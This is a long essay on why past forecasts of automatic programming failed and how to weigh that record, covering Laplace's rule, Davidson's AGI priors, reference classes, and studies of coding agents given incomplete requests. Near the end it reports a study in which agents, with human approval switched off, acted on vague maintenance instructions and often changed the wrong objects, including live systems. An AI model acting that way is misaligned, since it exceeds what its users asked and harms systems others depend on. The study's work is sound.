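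The sceptics of early AI had a better record on timing. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested that language translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single part had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, and Shannon was wrong only if he meant the hardware, since today's networks run on digital chips. In 1963 he said he expected nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks for a decade or two, which was also right.

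The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial attack, in a 1965 report that compared AI research to alchemy. Many AI researchers dismissed him as ill-informed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) credits Dreyfus with correctly predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He had seen a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. The paper also credits him with understanding how much people rely on context and unconscious processing to recognise objects and interpret ambiguous sentences.

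But Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with that ambiguity, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language models have since refuted the claim about ambiguity much more thoroughly. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the techniques of his day. Read that way, Dreyfus was right about those techniques, but he had given no good reason to expect later ones to have the same limits.

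In 1965 it would have been hard to know whom to believe. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, Minsky, Shannon and two other leading researchers expected that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, and think that by any reasonable standard of the time it deserved more trust than Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study would have brought him close to the views of Shannon and Pierce, but that with fewer than 15 hours, spent mostly talking to optimists, he might well have become an optimist himself.

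Some sceptics were right about timing for poor reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, but he never seems to have explained why human brains would escape the same limit. He also appeared to argue that machines could not learn, even though he admitted that some programs already learned to play games. Taube would have looked correct for decades, but so would anyone who rejected every AI forecast without reading it. A long run of correct rejections is therefore weak evidence that a sceptic understood the problem.

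Parnas tied his forecast more closely to his reasons. In 1985 he wrote that he could not build trustworthy software for Reagan's missile defence and didn't expect 20 years of research to change that. By 2005 nobody had built such a system. He also doubted that another language would match the advance made by the first compilers. That held up for some time, as Rich and Waters still thought in 1992 that FORTRAN was arguably the greatest step so far.

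Parnas's comments on AI have a more mixed record. He distrusted rule-based programs, whose developers added a new rule whenever an old one failed, because nobody could tell when such a program would go wrong. His example was the most famous expert system of the time, which configured orders for VAX computers. He had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. Even so, by 1986 it was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. He admired some other AI programs, but he thought that most AI work was specific to the problem at hand and that the field had no distinctive body of techniques. That view no longer holds, because developers now use much the same methods to train neural networks for speech, images, text and code.

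Rich and Waters made a similar mistake in 1992, although they were building programming tools themselves. They wrote that conversation in natural language was far beyond AI, and that there was no hint of a machine with expert knowledge of every field in which people wanted software. Both statements were accurate then but are now out of date. Rich and Waters also concluded that the popular idea of automatic programming, in which a user writes a brief request and receives a finished program, was probably unachievable, partly because the machine would need this kind of broad knowledge. That need is no longer a reason to think it unachievable.

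The sceptics were most reliable when they criticised particular methods or said that something would take a long time, and less reliable when they treated the limits of the machines of their day as limits on all future ones. The track records of Dreyfus and Parnas therefore give some support to a claim that today's coding agents have a specific weakness, but much less to a claim that no machine will ever overcome it.

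### Which forecasts people remember

Most early AI papers gave no estimate of how fast the field would progress. Muehlhauser suggests that many researchers may have been more doubtful than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to put their doubts in writing. Later writers then chose the most striking of the published predictions. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined a long partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He passed on an estimate that this period might last 15 years, and added that it could be 10 or 500. His forecast is less striking than Simon's but describes the following decades better.

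A fairer method is to score all of one forecaster's predictions. Armstrong and colleagues did this with Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged them in random order, allowing two extra years for each to come true. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. A critic or an admirer could have filled a long article with genuine examples from this record. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, so forecasters remember selectively too.

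A list of failed automatic-programming forecasts, however long, doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of forecasts, which the sceptics' lists leave out. Twenty failures would be damning if people had made only 25 forecasts, but would mean little if they had made 500 and most of the others had come true.

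## How much a run of failures should lower a forecast

If the seven waves of programming tools since the 1950s are the complete record, and success means ending companies' need for programmers, then all seven failed and the success rate is zero. That doesn't mean the next attempt can't succeed, because a first success always follows a record without any.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a method that lowers a forecast with each failure but never to zero. He treated each attempt as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at first that every chance between 0 and 100% was equally likely. Each failure makes the higher chances less credible, so after n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and calculating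 the ordinary success rate.

With seven failed waves behind it, the eighth wave, AI, has a 1/9 chance of ending the need for programmers, or about 11%.

The rule also gives the chance of at least one success in several trials. The next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and if it does, the one after that fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3). Continuing this way, the probability that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the probability that at least one succeeds is m/(n + m + 1). If every year since the mid-1950s is a trial, there have been about 70 failures, and the chance of a success within five years is 5/76, or about 7%.

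The 11% and the 7% differ mainly because they cover different periods. A new wave has come about once a decade, and the yearly count gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years.

The choice of time unit matters more when the record is short. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and finds 48%. Dividing the decade into smaller units brings the answer closer to 50%. The paper's corrected formula gives 50% regardless of the unit. After T years without an event, it puts the chance of at least one in the next t years at t/(T + t). For programming, with T = 70 and t = 5, that is 5/75, which is still about 7%.

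The starting date makes a much bigger difference. Someone might argue for counting only the years since language models began writing useful code. If there have been four such years, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the next five.

Scoring the waves differently also changes the answer. If compilers count as a success, the record is one in seven, and the rule gives (1 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or about 22%. Counting all four waves that took over at least part of the work they were built for raises the figure to 5/9, or about 56%. But that 56% is the chance that AI will take over at least part of the work it is built for, not that companies will stop needing programmers.

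### Starting from a more realistic guess

Laplace's rule has a worse fault, which is clearest before the first trial, when it gives a 50% chance of success. Tom Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* (2022) uses the example of the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, which by this rule had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule would also have given assemblers and FORTRAN a 50% chance of ending the need for programmers, although IBM had not promised that.

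Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had already developed a more careful version for Open Philanthropy. He wanted to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learned how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

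Davidson had to choose a starting date, a definition of a trial, the chance of success on the first trial (50% in Laplace's rule), and how fast failures lower that chance. At his usual setting for the last of these, a first-trial chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

His example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country shows that a run of failures lowers a forecast most when the starting estimate was high. After ten days without rain, a traveller who began by thinking there was a 1/2 chance of rain each day lowers the estimate to 1/12, while one who began at 1/50 lowers it only to 1/60.

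To choose a starting chance for AGI, Davidson looked at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Yearly chance of success it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3000 and 1/50, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate | Most informative; the 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, because a higher figure would imply too many breakthroughs at once | Weakly informative |
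| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130, because they are so rare | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative, although the data are the best |

He settled on about 1/300, and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

With calendar years as trials, this gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the total work researchers had done as a trial gives 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system gives 15%. These figures are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so the same 16 years would include more trials. Combining the three, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Laplace's rule on its own gives 20%. If nobody had built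 AGI by 2025, his combined estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6%, though much of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16.

These figures are not forecasts about AI coding, because AGI is a more demanding goal and Davidson deliberately left out what people know about what AI systems can do. But his formula also works for the 70 years in which automation failed to end the need for programmers. With a starting yearly chance of 1/300, the chance of success within five years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.3% after 70. With Laplace's starting yearly chance of 50%, it falls from 83% to 7%.

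Anyone who now puts the chance at 1% must therefore have thought it very unlikely from the start, or have some other reason. Davidson likewise found that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from believing, before any research began, that developing it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless and thought it made no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson accepts that the trials aren't literal. He treats them as a convenient way to spread probability over the amounts of time, labour or computing power that AGI might need, and argues that other ways of doing so would give similar results. This defence is reasonable for years of research but weaker for waves of programming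 tools, because FORTRAN and a menu-driven program generator were too different for anyone to expect them to have had the same chance of success.

### Adding new evidence

Bayes's rule adjusts a base rate for new evidence, and it is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 1/9 means odds of 1:8, or one chance of success for every eight of failure. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

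Suppose a coding agent builds and maintains a company's accounting system for a year without a programmer's help. Say the chance of this is 60% if AI is going to end the need for programmers, and 10% if it isn't. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds that AI will end that need go from 1:8 to 6:8, a probability of about 43%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 90 situations like this one, AI would end the need for programmers in 10. The agent would manage the accounting system in 6 of those 10 and in 8 of the other 80. So AI would end the need for programmers in 6 of the 14 situations where the agent manages the accounting system.

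Someone who started at 7% would reach 30% on the same evidence, and someone who started at 22% would reach 63%. The starting point still matters, but a single strong result can outweigh many past failures. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would cancel the effect of all seven failures, returning the probability to the 50% that Laplace's rule gives before the first trial.

A forecast is also evidence, but past false alarms can make it almost worthless by showing how often vendors announce the end of programming when it isn't coming. Suppose they announce it 95% of the time when it is coming and 90% of the time when it isn't. Another announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, and would raise a probability of 11% to about 12%.

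Past failed forecasts don't weaken a direct measurement the way they weaken a new forecast. If a coding agent attempts 100 new programming tasks and 80 of its programs pass hidden tests, the failed forecasts of 1982 have no bearing on whether those programs work. The result could still mislead if the tasks were easier than real work or the model saw the answers in training, but an investigator can check for these faults, which don't become more likely each time a forecaster is wrong. A vendor's record does matter if the vendor ran the test itself, because readers then have to trust that it reported the result honestly.

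It would also be double counting to discount a measurement because earlier forecasts failed. Those failures have already lowered the starting odds to 1:8.

Optimists can double count evidence too. Two results with a likelihood ratio of 6 each would raise the odds from 1:8 to 36:8, a probability of about 82%, but only if the second result would be just as informative to someone who already knew the first. If an agent does well on two collections of short, clearly described problems, the second score adds little evidence.

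### Failures with a common cause

The seven failures may not be separate pieces of evidence either. Laplace recognized that someone who knows why a run has continued can make a better forecast than his rule, which uses only the run's length. His best-known example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. He added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than the rule suggests.

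Suppose all seven waves failed to end the need for programmers because somebody still had to work out exactly what each program should do. Let c be the probability that this obstacle remains with AI. Let p0 be the probability that AI ends the need for programmers if the obstacle remains, and p1 the probability if it doesn't. The forecast is then c·p0 + (1 − c)·p1.

Suppose a forecast has a 2% chance of coming true if the old obstacle still holds (p0) and a 50% chance if it doesn't (p1). p1 is well below 1 because there might be other obstacles, such as the work of checking programs or a growing demand for software. Someone who is 90% sure that the old obstacle still holds should give the forecast about a 7% chance, while someone who is 30% sure should give it about 36%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about five even if they agreed on every fact about FORTRAN, COBOL and CASE tools.

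They disagree only about c, and for a sceptic the other two numbers matter much less. At a c of 0.9, raising p0 from 0.02 to 0.05 adds less than three percentage points, and raising p1 from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three. For someone who thinks the obstacle has probably gone, with a c of 0.3, the same increase in p1 takes the forecast from 36% to 57%. So people who come to agree about the old obstacle may then have to argue about the remaining ones.

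The history gives some information about c. Suppose that either something blocked all seven waves, or each wave had an even chance of success. Seven failures are certain in the first case and have a probability of 1/128 in the second. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should now be 99% sure that something was blocking the waves.

How much a run of failures should lower a forecast depends on how likely success would have been if it were possible. Davidson calculated how much 64 years of failure should raise the probability that AGI can never exist, starting from 20% in 1956. If AGI, assuming it was possible, had a 1/10 chance of arriving in the first year, that probability should rise to 67%. If AGI had a 1/300 chance, the probability should rise only to 23%, because 64 years without AGI would be no surprise.

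Even near certainty that an obstacle once existed doesn't show that it still does. Every tool in the record came before today's language models, so ten more failures from the 1980s would only strengthen the evidence that the obstacle existed then.

A sceptic can answer that people thought each new tool had solved the problem. If all seven waves were attempts to remove the obstacle, Laplace's rule gives AI a 1/9 chance of being the first to succeed. That makes c equal to 8/9 and the forecast about 7%.

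But most of the earlier tools weren't built to decide what a program should do. Suppose only two of the seven waves were serious attempts to remove the obstacle. Laplace's rule then gives AI a 1/4 chance, which makes c 0.75 and the forecast 14%. Evidence about language models can move c much further. Suppose they do something that would be six times as likely if the obstacle were gone as if it were still in place. The odds that it has gone then rise from 1:3 to 6:3, which lowers c to 1/3 and raises the forecast to 34%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that a few relevant failures plus a test of the obstacle can be more informative than a long list of failures.

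### Examples chosen to make a point

All of this assumes that the seven waves are a fair sample. In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised people who argue from hand-picked examples. They kept telling him that AI wouldn't be dangerous because some earlier fear, in one case about coffee, had come to nothing. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

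Alexander answered people who argued from false alarms by pointing out that many people had worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which went on to do great harm. To argue from false alarms, someone would have to show that they are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubted that anyone had done this or perhaps ever could. The coffee example was also a poor one, because kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise revolutions in England and France.

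Alexander admitted that he had once liked a similar argument, based on a story the AI researcher Stuart Russell often told. In it, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which hardly anyone would deny, but not how often experts are wrong or whether they are wrong about AI.

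He also explained why it matters who chose the example. Suppose two armies are well matched and there are 100 ways to compare them. Anyone who wants to argue that one side will win can find something it does better, such as building tanks. A listener who knows this learns almost nothing from hearing about the tanks, but would learn a little if the speaker had picked the comparison at random.

The same is true of someone who lists failed forecasts without the total. With 40 forecasts to choose from, a sceptic could list seven failures whether half of the 40 had come true or only two, so the list has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But if those seven were the only forecasts anyone had made, they would favour the lower success rate by about 90 to 1. All seven would fail 70% of the time if each had a 5% chance of coming true, but less than 1% of the time if each had an even chance.

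The seven waves of programming tools are closer to the complete list than to the sceptic's selection, because they cover the main kinds of tool, including some that worked well. This makes them much better evidence than the story about coffee, which resembles AI only in that someone feared it. All seven waves were attempts to reduce the work of programming, and they are few enough to examine individually, so Alexander's doubt that anyone could establish the rates is less of a problem here.

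His objection does apply to lists of quotations, such as those that put Herbert Simon's forecast next to a headline from 1987. It applies equally to any list of sceptics who were wrong.

Warnings of harm also differ from forecasts of what a tool will do, because a warning can lead people to prevent the harm and then look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle dates after 1999, and when little went wrong, some people concluded that the danger had never been real. Nobody prevented COBOL or CASE tools from ending the need for programmers, so the failure of those forecasts is easier to interpret.

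### Choosing the reference class

Forecasting from the record of similar cases, instead of from the details of the case at hand, is often called taking the outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, complained that people had stretched the phrase to cover different methods, such as extending a trend, averaging several models, trusting experts, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting claims that sound strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases.

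Kokotajlo worried that people trusted weaker forecasting methods because those methods shared the name "outside view" with a stronger one. Studies had found that people often forecast better when they start from how often something has happened in similar cases. Those studies don't support someone who says "on the outside view" and means that automated AI research sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method.

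His advice is useful for arguments about AI coding. A sceptic who counts failed waves is using a reference class, and others can ask which waves belong in it. A sceptic who adds five years to every forecast because software projects run late is correcting for a bias, and should explain why the correction is five years rather than one or twenty. A sceptic who objects only that the idea sounds absurd hasn't used the history.

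Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One argued that the phrase still marks a real difference between looking for patterns and working out how something happens. But Kokotajlo wrote that he loved reference classes. The harder problem is that forecasters can usually find several and may pick the one that gives the answer they wanted.

Another reader gave a good reply to this worry, based on the large tournaments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people forecast political events. Any coup or election belongs to many reference classes, and the contestants had no fixed rule for choosing among them, but using reference classes still seemed to help. This is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about AI as well, although Tetlock's contestants could draw on many past coups and elections, while there have been only seven waves of programming tools.

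The same reader described a case where a reference class had been useful. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect when computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers matched a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had called machines insect-like around 1990, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the AI of the 1970s the same way. If people compare such different machines to insects, the comparison isn't worth much. Someone else replied that Bostrom may have been joking. Either way, the earlier cases are a reason to distrust loose comparisons with insects, though this criticism largely wouldn't apply to a careful measurement of what insects and machines can do.

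Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy, not using a proper reference class, if the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from each other. His example of a proper reference class was someone predicting how late their Christmas presents will be this year from how late they were in previous years.

Whether AI coding passes this test depends on which features matter. FORTRAN, fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets differ so much in how people use them that, by that standard, a coding agent is one more variation. But all three need exact instructions in a form their designers set in advance, and a language model doesn't.

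## The argument that language models differ because they accept informal specifications

Language models can work from an informal specification, which is the main reason to think that the record of past failures doesn't apply to them. But every earlier tool was also new in some way, and a forecaster could easily pick out whatever language models do well and claim that the earlier tools failed for lack of it. The best answer to that objection comes from two researchers who doubted that a machine could program from a brief request.

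### Conditions from before language models

Rich and Waters published a list of myths about automatic programming in 1988 and expanded it in 1992. They attacked the "cocktail party" idea that users need to know only their own field and the machine needs to know only programming. They answered each myth with an account of what programming is really like, and together these answers describe what a machine serving such users would have to do.

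A tool that accepted informal specifications would need knowledge of the user's field. People can be brief only with a listener who knows the subject at least as well as they do, because the listener must understand the terms and fill in whatever they leave out. "Depreciate the vans as usual" is enough for a company's accountant, but not for a programmer who has never heard of depreciation. A tool for everyone would need such knowledge of every field, which no machine had at the time, so researchers had to give up part of the goal. Some stopped trying to serve end users and designed better languages for programmers. Others covered only one narrow field. Rich and Waters gave up full automation and built an assistant for programmers.

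The machine would also have to work from an incomplete description, because they thought a complete one was impossible. Their example is a cash machine. In a simple description, the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. This leaves out the layout of every screen, the response time, how the bank protects passwords from its own staff, and how to handle each possible fault. For example, somebody has to decide what happens to the money if the line to the bank fails after the bank has debited the account but before the notes come out.

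Some people compared requirements to legal contracts, meant to guarantee an acceptable result. Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith, because anyone who wants to cheat can do so while still following the contract's wording. They wanted the machine to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, instead of doing the least that the words required.

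Reasonable assumptions can still be wrong, so the machine would have to explain them and let the user correct them. Users also start with a vague idea, change their minds when they see a first version, and want advice, such as being told that a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster program. With an ordinary user, this requires conversation in natural language, which was then far beyond AI.

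None of the seven earlier waves of tools came close to meeting all these conditions. If that is why those tools didn't end the need for programmers, their failure is weak evidence about a machine that does meet the conditions. Rich and Waters wrote the list decades before today's language models, so they can't have chosen the conditions to suit these models.

Meeting the conditions might still not be enough. Rich and Waters thought users would have to write, debug and maintain their descriptions much as programmers do with programs. They expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners, which help people get much more done but still leave them to clean the house, than self-cleaning ovens, which only need someone to push a button.

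### Early programs that accepted English

Researchers in the 1970s had already tried to build machines that met some of these conditions. Heidorn's 1976 *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue* compared four projects to build systems meant to discuss a user's needs in English and then write the program. Heidorn, who worked at IBM, had built such a system himself. According to *English as a very high level language for simulation programming*, it discussed a simple queuing problem with the user, such as how long customers wait for a free clerk, and wrote a program to simulate the queue. It could also describe the problem back to the user in English. It used hand-written rules to interpret and produce sentences.

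A group at the University of Southern California was more ambitious. *Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975) described a system meant to accept loose descriptions from non-programmers in any field. The system's first test was a set of 14 sentences adapted from the manual of a real system that sorted incoming messages and sent them to the right offices.

Such a system had to resolve ambiguous instructions. For example, the message system searched each message for keywords, and each keyword had a list of offices attached. The manual's rule was to assign those offices to the message if they had not "already been assigned", but it was unclear whether this meant assigned to the message or to the keyword. Every office on the list was already assigned to the keyword, so under the second reading the rule would never do anything. A program that checks whether a condition could ever make a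 difference can therefore conclude that the writer meant the message.

When the system couldn't settle a question this way, it could either ask the user or wait for later sentences to help. Balzer also described guessing and going back if the guess failed, which the system could not yet do.

In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977), Balzer, Goldman and Wile defended this approach against the trend towards more formal specifications. They argued that informality "will always exist" while somebody is working out what they want, so the only choice is whether a computer helps to formalize the specification or a person does it alone. A computer could at least be methodical, recording every assumption and asking whenever it found more than one possible reading.

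These systems stayed narrow because people had to supply nearly all the knowledge by hand. Balzer's group had no parser for the English, so they converted the sentences into a structured form themselves. They expected other researchers to provide a parser soon. They had written only the rules their one example needed, and Balzer warned that rules for new fields might conflict with the old ones. He hoped that by the end of 1976 the group could add a field of similar size in under a week. The 1977 prototype handled two examples, and new examples still exposed problems that required new capabilities.

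The system could also misinterpret a sentence without detecting the mistake. In the manual, the number of copies an office received was "a function of" whether the office had to act on the message or only know about it. The system interpreted this to mean that nothing else affected the number, but the writer meant that other things did too. Balzer expected this to cause an error that someone could find only by watching the finished program run.

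### A short example with three gaps

Rich and Waters used a function called EvalOctal to compare ways of describing a program. In their English description, the function checks whether a string of characters contains an octal number, possibly with blanks around it, and returns the number's decimal value if it does or −1 if it doesn't. Octal numbers use only the digits 0 to 7, so 17 in octal is 15 in decimal.

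Rich and Waters pointed out three gaps in this seemingly clear description. It doesn't specify the data type of the result, whether the number may have a sign, or what to do if it is too big for the computer to store.

A compiler can't process the English description, so a programmer has to decide what it leaves unspecified. Rich and Waters' Pascal version returns an integer, with −1 signaling failure. It rejects signed numbers so that −1 can't also be a valid answer, but it doesn't check for numbers that are too big. On a computer that stores integers in 16 bits and wraps around on overflow, the octal number 177777 comes out as −1, so the function would reject a valid octal number. The compiler would accept either this version or one that allowed signs.

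Compilers do fill some small gaps. Balzer and colleagues pointed out that a compiler uses the declared types to work out whether an addition involves whole numbers or decimals. Programmers accept this because the rule is simple and always gives a single answer.

*Synthesis* (1979) describes a system called DEDALUS, which started from a statement of a program's purpose, with no hint of the method, and transformed it step by step into a program. Such a system might have derived the method of multiplying the running total by eight and adding the next digit. But a person first had to define formally which strings count as octal numbers, including whether they can have signs, and what kind of result to return. If that definition used mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, the overflow problem would appear only when the program ran on a real computer. DEDALUS automated the search for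 a method, which is one half of the dilemma Parnas described, but a person still had to decide what the request left unspecified.

A language model can start from the English description. It will normally write a function that returns an integer, since functions of this kind usually do. It can also rule out signs by the same reasoning as Rich and Waters. The third gap, overflow, depends on the programming language. Python's integers can grow until they fill the memory, so overflow doesn't arise, while in C the model has to add a check or leave overflow unhandled. If the user dislikes the result, they can change it with another sentence, such as "treat anything too big as an error".

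A model can also introduce errors by following common coding patterns. A common way to do this in Python is to remove the blanks and pass the string to a built-in function that converts numbers from any base. That function accepts minus signs, so −1 would again have two meanings. It also accepts the prefix that marks octal numbers in code, which the description never mentions. The program would look tidy and give the right answer for 17. A test with a negative number would expose the problem, but only if someone, or the model itself, ran one.

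### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model learns about subjects such as queues and message routing from its training text, so nobody has to write rules about them. It is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which includes many descriptions of programs alongside the code that implements them, as well as accounting manuals, medical articles and complaints about airline bookings. From these it picks up both what people in a field usually mean and how programmers usually turn that into code. Balzer's group hoped to add a field in a week, whereas a trained language model already has some knowledge of most fields that people have written about at length.

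*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested how far this went in models of up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The only code Google had trained these models on came from web pages, rather than collections of source code. About 14 million of those pages contained both code and text, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites.

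"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models" (2021) introduced a set of 974 small programming tasks, most of them described in a single sentence. The model also saw three tests that each program had to pass, so the specifications weren't entirely informal. The largest model solved 59.6% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of 80 attempts was correct.

Some of the descriptions were ambiguous. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle. In a grid of two rows and three columns, that could mean the 6 small squares or all 8, including the two larger ones. After the researchers clarified descriptions and corrected some of the tests, the model's success rate on 100 of the tasks rose from 63% to 79%.

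Conversation helped more in another experiment, in which people gave the model short hints in ordinary language about what was wrong with its program or what the task meant. Its success rate rose from 30% without hints to 65% after four rounds of hints. This was the kind of dialogue Rich and Waters had called for, but a person still had to notice each mistake.

Another serious weakness was that even the largest models usually could not predict what a given program would output. The researchers took this as a sign that the models did not really understand the code. A coding agent can work around this by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. It can correct many mistakes without a person's help if they cause a visible error.

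### How agents handle incomplete requests

More recent studies have deliberately withheld information from agents. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of problems in open-source software, removing details such as error messages and pieces of code. Agents tried to fix the problems with the full reports, with the shortened ones, and with the shortened ones plus a simulated user who could answer questions.

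The agents asked questions only when the researchers told them to. When they had to ask, they fixed up to 74% more problems than they did from the shortened reports alone. Sonnet 4, the newest Claude model in the study, reached 89% of the performance it had with full information, compared with 54% for the older Llama 3.1. Most models were bad at telling whether a report was missing important information, though Sonnet 4 judged this correctly 89% of the time.

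*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more realistic test, with 100 software projects based on jobs for which clients on the freelance site Upwork had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then built the software without further help. A project counted as complete only if it passed every acceptance test. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects, and the weakest completed 39%.

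Li and colleagues also measured how much the questions helped. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, completed 6% of the projects when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between having incomplete and full requirements. The 6% probably understates how good the model's assumptions were, because the tests also depended on details that no freelancer could have guessed, such as the exact format of the inputs. The model failed a quarter of the projects even with the full requirements, so some of its failures had other causes.

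After talking to the client, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. When the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing at first, the answer was still wrong only about 3% to 6% of the time across all nine models. Misunderstanding ordinary language made the systems of the 1970s fail, but it is now a fairly small part of the problem.

However, the simulated client was unusually helpful because it knew all the requirements, never changed its mind, and had a second AI system checking its replies. In the real Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. An agent that asks all its questions before starting might never hear about the rest, which came up later.

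The agents in both studies also had instructions to ask questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such instructions. They gave the agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service, and worded each job in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague. They also switched off the step in which a person approves each action.

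When agents acted on an instruction that named the exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. When they acted on an instruction with a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 9%, and 75% of the time they changed something they shouldn't have. Agents still acted on these vague instructions in about 60% of runs. They were almost as likely to act on a live system that other people depended on as on an isolated one.

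Ji and colleagues used smaller or older models than the other 2026 study did, so the failure rates they report are a poor guide to the best agents. Their comparison between models is more useful, because it shows that how often an agent asks questions is separate from how skilled it is. DeepSeek-v4 did the job correctly most often, but it also changed the wrong thing most often, and it asked a question in fewer than 2% of runs, compared with about 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own coding tool as in a rival tool, so developers can probably fix part of this problem by changing the software around the model, without improving the model itself.

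Agents now meet several of Rich and Waters' conditions. They can hold a conversation, they know something about most fields, and they can start work from an incomplete request. They don't reliably know a particular company's customs, which they have to find in its files or ask about. They also don't reliably judge when an assumption is safe and when to ask, which working in good faith requires.

This is still a large change from the seven earlier waves, because none of those tools could have completed even one of the Upwork projects alone from a client's incomplete request. It is strong evidence that a programmer no longer has to translate every request into exact instructions, but much weaker evidence that nobody has to work out what the program should do, since the simulated client already knew.

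### Dijkstra's objection

Some critics thought programming in ordinary language would be a mistake even if machines could manage it. The best-known statement of this view is *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979). He wrote that people had always complained about how much care programming demanded, and that they blamed the formal notation. But he thought the notation made the work manageable, because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and these exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language.

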